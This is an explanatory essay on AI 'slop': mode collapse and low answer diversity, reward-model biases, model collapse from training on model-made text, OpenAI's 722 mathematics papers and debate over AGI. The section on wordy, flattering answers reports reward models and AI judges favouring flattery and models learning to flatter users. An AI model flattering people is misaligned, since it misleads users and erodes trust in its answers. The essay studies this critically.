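Word frequency in the training text doesn't by itself determine which answer the models favor. Parikh found that their favorite was the most frequent of the candidate words in only 14 of 96 categories. When asked for a vegetable, the models named "potato" only 4 times in 828, although it is more common than "carrot" in ordinary text. Nobody has yet explained why the models favor one answer over the others.

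Studies disagree about which stage of training causes the main loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training destroyed it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the same training method gave different results with different data, which may explain such conflicts. All of this evidence comes from open models, so applying it to GPT-6 or Claude is an inference.

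### Tested remedies for sameness

Raising the temperature makes a model's output more varied, but it also reduces the advantage that training gives good answers. The setting raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Applied to whole answers, a temperature of 3 exactly cancels an exponent of 3 and restores the original 50%, 30% and 20%. But if training had made a good answer 1,000 times as likely as an equally typical bad one, the same temperature would reduce that ratio to 10.

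Many users can't change the temperature. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, 47 of the 105 models ignored the request, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onward. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that answers stayed too similar even at high temperatures.

Zhang and colleagues proposed changing the prompt instead. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. This raised measured diversity in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. The researchers also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

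| | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the benefit came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or slightly worse. On one set of simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when the prompt asked only for answers and 87% when it also asked for their probabilities.

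Asking newer models for originality makes them use the most common idea less often, but it may not widen their range of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for metaphors on 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among the metaphors that a model could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the share that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

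*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters outside creative writing. It compares math problems and essay comments from teachers with those from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the models' comments, 73% asked the student for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling, compared with 48% of the teachers'. Prompts that asked for variety changed the wording much more than the kind of work students had to do, and so did further training of two small models.

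Developers have tried to correct the training itself. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods, including DivPO, which trains a model to favour good but rare answers. In the formula, this training lowers α towards zero or below. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output varies too much, and that fine-tuning can raise or lower variety towards a chosen level.

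A developer can use later training to change how closely a large model's answers match those of other models. DeepSeek's V3.2 and its earlier V3-0324 come from the same original pre-training, but in Parikh's census, V3.2's answers were only about a third as common among other models' answers as V3-0324's were. Some of the difference disappeared at a temperature of zero, which suggests that V3.2 samples more widely but that its first choices are fairly ordinary.

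### Why answers are wordy, vague and flattering

Typicality explains why answers resemble each other, but not why so many are padded or flattering. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the padding and flattery to the models that score answers during training. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. In one example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They then compared the scoring models' choices with those of human raters.

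The scoring models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time across five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness). The four reward models disagreed with it more than half the time on jargon and on vagueness. They also chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but people mostly liked the lists too. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

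The bias may start with small preferences that training can amplify. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, people had picked it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Reward models are usually built on the assumption that the log of the odds of preferring one answer equals the difference in reward, which gives reward differences of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon. The earlier formula then multiplies each answer's odds by exp(difference/β). If β is 0.1, a list makes an answer about 600 times as likely as an otherwise equal one without it, and jargon makes it about 6 times as likely. These estimates hold only if the feature itself caused the preference.

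Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was always the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found that all of them still rewarded agreement with the user, though the four newer ones did so much less than the old one.

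Correcting one fault can also encourage another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that if developers stop rewarding length, models may learn to use flattery or a confident tone instead, because all three correlate with quality in the ratings. Written rules don't necessarily prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) examined ratings from a Gemma model given instructions from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages flattery. A reward model fitted to those ratings still gave flattery a positive weight. Forbidding positive weights for undesirable behavior made the reward model less sensitive to the user's stated opinions. This is a promising fix for faults that developers can name in advance.

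### Training on model-made text

Karpathy's complaint about the three jokes was about training, and it explains his warning that models can't learn for long from their own writing. He said that if you ask a model to reflect on a book chapter ten times, you get the same reflection each time, and that the model gets worse if it trains on too many of these reflections.

This kind of repeated training leads to what researchers call model collapse. A simple version uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. Draw *n* values from it, fit a new curve to them, draw *n* values from the new curve, and repeat. On average, each new curve's variance, a measure of spread, is 1 − 1/*n* times the previous curve's, because each fit measures spread around the sample's own average instead of the true one. With *n* = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

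Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the average variance, but random errors still build up from round to round, and in a typical run the variance falls to about 36% of its starting value. Rare things disappear first. If a fact appears in one document in every 1,000, there is a 14% chance that a sample of 2,000 documents won't contain it, and a model trained only on that sample can't recover it.

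Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that careless training on model-made content caused "irreversible defects", in which rare events vanished and the model's behavior narrowed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if models train only on model-made data.

Few developers would do that, and keeping the original data makes a great difference. The same bell curve shows how much:

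| What each round uses | What happens to the expected variance |
|---|---|
| 100 values from the last curve | Falls to 37% after 100 rounds and keeps falling |
| 100 values, about 1% of them fresh from the original curve | Settles at about 66% |
| 100 values, about 10% of them fresh from the original curve | Settles at about 95% |
| All earlier values plus 100 new ones from the last curve | Never falls below 98% |

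The bell-curve example helps reconcile claims about real models that seem to conflict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) says that even 1% real data changes the outcome, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small, fixed shares aren't enough. In the example, 1% real data prevents total collapse, but a third of the variance is still lost. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reports that adding model-made data to the original data, without replacing any of it, has proved more robust.

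Language models are much more complicated than a bell curve, and results vary when real and model-made data are mixed. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% model-made data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies a kind of model used to make images, cites other work in which model-made data did no lasting harm or even helped.

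*SynthSentry* (2026) reports that training on model-made data can work well when something verifies the answers, such as a proof checker or a set of tests. It also notes that most remedies assume developers control how the data is made or have labels for it. That assumption often fails for web text, where a page may not reveal that a model wrote it.

Mode collapse makes the problem worse. Suppose a model gives three equally good answers 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. If its successor learns those proportions and then goes through the same preference training, again with an exponent of 3, the shares become 99%, 1% and almost zero. More varied prompts can help prevent this. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 math problems each and trained smaller models on the results. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the smaller models' average score on math tests from 32.8%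 to 30.6%, while training on problems from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

If model-made text on the web were already narrowing new models, later models should be more alike than earlier ones. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues at Duke University, 2026) reports that variety fell over three years of releases. In Parikh's census, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time, but some recent Claude models became less so. The census showed no clear overall trend after small models were separated from large ones. Changes in fine-tuning could produce the same pattern, so neither study shows that model collapse has begun.

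### Prompts and products

Companies also make choices after the main training that reduce variety. Yun and colleagues found that the hidden markers that chat products put around each message make answers to open-ended requests more alike. Reasoning before answering can have a similar effect. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. With reasoning on, their answers were on average about one and a half times as common among other models' answers as with it off. A user who wants an unusual name for a shop may therefore do better with reasoning off, although models are worse at algebra that way.

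Karpathy thinks AI companies haven't tried very hard to fix the problem because most tasks don't need variety. Someone who asks for a tax rule wants the right answer, and it doesn't matter that everyone else gets the same one. Variety is also harder to evaluate than correctness. He said developers could probably force a model to vary more, but it might start using extremely rare words or drift into a language of its own.

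Users who can't retrain a model can still change which outputs are typical by putting examples in the prompt. When Fortier and colleagues gave an untuned model nature-themed examples, its metaphors shifted towards mist, seeds and fog, and less common examples moderately reduced the sameness. But if many people use the same prompt, they will still get much the same results, as the durian example shows.

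## Does slop show that AGI is far off?

People who complain about slop often take it as a sign that AGI is a long way off. They seldom write the argument out, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Much of what AI produces is slop.
2. Slop shows that the systems lack understanding or judgment.
3. General intelligence requires both.
4. So AGI is far off.

Even if all three premises are true, they show at most that AGI hasn't arrived. To show that it is far off, a critic also has to argue that the missing abilities will take years to build, and recent experience with slop gives little support for that. Karpathy complained about slop from coding agents in October 2025 and was relying on those agents by December. AI bug reports to curl went from mostly worthless to mostly accurate in about a year.

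The premises still matter, because a serious lack of judgment would be a good reason to doubt anyone who says AGI is already here.

### Whose output do people see?

The first premise is true of much of what people see online, but published content is a poor sample of what AI can do. Suppose careless publishers using cheap models produce 95% of AI articles, and 60% of those are slop. Careful users of the best models produce the other 5%, and 10% of those are slop. A reader would find that 57.5% of AI articles are slop but would learn almost nothing about the best models.

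Slop would be common whether AGI were near or far, because cheap content makes money either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is far off, and that widespread slop is 99% likely if AGI is far off and 90% likely if it is near. Seeing widespread slop should raise their 50% to only about 52%.

In October 2026 Karpathy estimated how few people have used the strongest systems. His rough figures appear in 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*:

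| Experience of AI | People | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Have hardly used a language model | About 6 billion | 75% |
| Occasionally use a free chatbot | 1 to 2 billion | 20% |
| Use the best commercial models heavily for technical work | About 20 million | 0.2% |
| Can use the laboratories' unreleased systems | About 5,000 | 0.00006% |

Microsoft's data fit the upper half of the table fairly well. According to 凤凰网, the company found that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That is about a billion people, which is at the low end of Karpathy's range for occasional users.

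Occasional users judge AI by what they get for free. Karpathy's example was a set of popular videos in which ChatGPT's voice mode couldn't work out that you have to drive to a car wash, not walk, because the car needs to be there. Willison (2026) points out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, which gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. People who laughed at it in April 2026 were therefore judging technology that was about two years old. Karpathy adds that even users with access to a strong model can't see what it can do from everyday questions, only from a large, difficult problem they care about.

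Karpathy works at Anthropic, which benefits if people believe its best systems are far better than the ones they have tried. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's best systems. But unreleased models produced both Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm and OpenAI's October mathematics papers, so he is right that some of the strongest AI is out of public view.

Poor access explains only part of the slop, though. Karpathy, an expert, was using the best commercial coding agents when he complained about slop in 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra, which often guesses when it doesn't know a fact, is a leading commercial model. Karpathy also said in April that even people who pay $200 a month see much less progress in writing and advice than in programming.

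### Is bland prose the best a model can write?

Mode collapse comes largely from how developers train models to be assistants. A fair test of the second premise, that bland output shows a limit of ability, would therefore change the training and see whether the blandness goes away. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues ran such a test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025).

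The researchers had AI models and people trained in graduate creative-writing programs write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages in pairs, without knowing who wrote them, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. Some readers had creative-writing degrees, and the rest were college-educated general readers. The researchers first gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only instructions and examples, then fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works.

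Readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the AI passages after fine-tuning. The odds ratio for style rose from 0.16 to 8.16, and for quality from 0.13 to 1.87. These figures are easy to misread, because 8.16 doesn't mean that the AI won eight times as often as it lost. The ratio divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's, which are the inverse of the AI's. If the AI wins with probability *p*, the ratio is therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))². With *p* = 0.74, the win rate the researchers' model predicts for style, that comes to about 8.1. The same conversion puts the AI's win rate before fine-tuning below 30%:

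| Readers and AI | AI closer to the author's style | AI better written |
|---|---|---|
| Readers with writing degrees, prompted AI | Under 30% | Under 30% |
| Readers with writing degrees, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 58% |
| General readers, fine-tuned AI | 80% | 70% |

This seems to be because fine-tuning removed the quirks of AI prose. Among the prompted passages, those that a detector rated as more obviously AI-written did worse with readers who had writing degrees.

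This is strong evidence that a model's ordinary prose isn't the best it can write, but much weaker evidence that it has good judgment. The authors' books contained thousands of good decisions for the model to imitate, and a short passage doesn't require a writer to decide whether a subplot is worth keeping. The human writers were also imitating someone else, so the result doesn't show that AI would beat them at their own work. Readers with writing degrees preferred the AI's passages much more clearly for style than for quality, which suggests the model had become better at imitating an author than at writing well.

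### OpenAI's 722 papers

Mathematics is a good place to test the link between slop and intelligence, because fluent prose can't make a false theorem true. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

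OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error that ruined its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. The three papers are 0.4% of the total, but that figure includes only the errors people had found.

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, warns that a reader still has to check what the code proves. It gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

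for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

This statement is well-formed in Lean but false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of it. The danger is that someone proves a true statement that isn't the one the paper claims.

That matters for some of OpenAI's papers. About 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. Xena calls the corollary impressive in itself and notes that OpenAI never said the code covered everything. By mid-November nobody had systematically done all the necessary checks, though the post gives no reason to expect failures.

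The writing was worse than the mathematics. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a complaint that most of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. OpenAI has promised better explanations and citations in future releases. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising the company, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

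Even correct papers can be a burden in large numbers. If a specialist needed 20 hours to read each one properly, all 722 would take about seven working years. Computer checking doesn't remove the problem. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI, but warns that a rush to put all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage if the work is done badly.

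Whether such papers are slop depends on the definition. Merriam-Webster's requires low quality, which hardly describes a solution to a problem mathematicians have worked on for 60 years. Willison's requires only that nobody asked for the content or reviewed it, so it could cover a correct paper that no mathematician had read. It is probably best to judge the theorem and the paper separately, since a badly written paper can contain an excellent result.

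Bad writing is also weak evidence of what AI can do if nobody tried to get better writing. In the same post, theHigherGeometer reports that someone asked Claude for a clearer version of one of the papers and got it. That is only one case, but it is consistent with the fine-tuning experiment.

Sometimes the person using the AI is the one who lacks understanding. Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told iNews24 that more and more papers come from people outside mathematics who use a language model to solve a small problem and don't understand the result. He finds many of these papers very hard to read.

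### The Fields medalists' objection

In September, before OpenAI released the papers, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to the companies' whole approach. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, posted by Tao (2026), they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a useful sign of progress because whoever solved it had probably found new ideas, which others could then simplify and teach. If companies rush to announce solutions, nobody has time to identify the new methods or credit earlier work. The medalists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

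A childhood story from Timothy Gowers, a medalist who didn't sign, shows how much someone can learn without reaching the answer. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered that repeatedly taking the differences between successive *n*th powers always leads to a constant, *n*!. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which in turn differ by 2. He would have been spared this work, but would have learned much less, if a machine had simply told him the theorem was true.

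The declaration begins by accepting that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, so it does not support the slop argument, although it may sound as if it does. It objects to what companies use that ability for. This objection would apply even more strongly to a superintelligent system, which could answer questions much faster than people could learn from the answers.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains replies from two mathematicians. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that standards of understanding have always changed, that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully absorbed, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to master. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have rewarded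 people for decades for publishing more papers. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at it. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving at the rest of mathematics.

AI's success in mathematics poses a dilemma for the slop argument. If solving problems that have defeated experts for decades takes understanding, then some AI systems have it, even if their prose is bad. If it doesn't, then a system can do much valuable intellectual work without understanding, and the third premise needs a better defense. A critic can reply that general intelligence also includes choosing worthwhile questions and explaining the answers. That standard is reasonable under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, but less clearly necessary under OpenAI's economic one.

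### Work that a computer can't check

A better version of the argument is based on how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, so models may become superhuman at proofs and code while their taste and judgment improve slowly. On this view, slop is evidence of which abilities the training has neglected. Cheap models and careless users wouldn't be enough to explain it, since the best models would have the same weakness.

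Karpathy accepts much of this, but he attributes the slower progress in writing and advice partly to lower revenue, which could stop mattering as soon as a company decided that better writing was worth the money. His other reason, the lack of an objective test, could be a lasting obstacle.

In METR's November results, models did poorly at open-ended tasks such as designing AI tests, which supports the idea of a gap between clean and messy work. The podcaster Rob Wiblin calls this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He thinks this year's evidence that AI is accelerating is less decisive than it first appears, partly because models still struggle with complex real-world work.

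But uncheckable work has improved quickly too. On the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, the best pass rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. On FrontierMath, where a computer can check the answers, the best score rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. The two tests started from very different levels, so it is fairer to compare the odds of success:

| | Rise in the odds | Time taken | Average time to double |
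|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 23-fold | About 9 months | 2.0 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 27-fold | 13 months | 2.7 months |

By this measure, the freelance work improved about three quarters as fast as the mathematics. Two benchmarks can't settle the question, and the freelance projects come with a complete brief, which removes much of the mess. Still, the figures suggest that AI is also improving at work judged by people, though it is behind there and improving a little more slowly. This doesn't fit the view that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answers.

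Companies can also train a model without an automatic checker. The fine-tuning experiment used good books instead, and a company could do the same with the work of excellent editors or lawyers. This is harder for a skill such as management, because managers rarely write down why they made a decision, and nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out.

The experiments that Wiblin describes come closer to testing this kind of judgment. They include simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organizes live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A café's profit or loss can serve as a score for its manager, but monthly figures provide only 12 results a year, each also affected by the weather and the neighborhood. A proof checker, by comparison, can mark thousands of attempts in a day. A company could train its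 model on a thousand simulated cafés, but the model would learn to please simulated customers, who may not behave like real ones.
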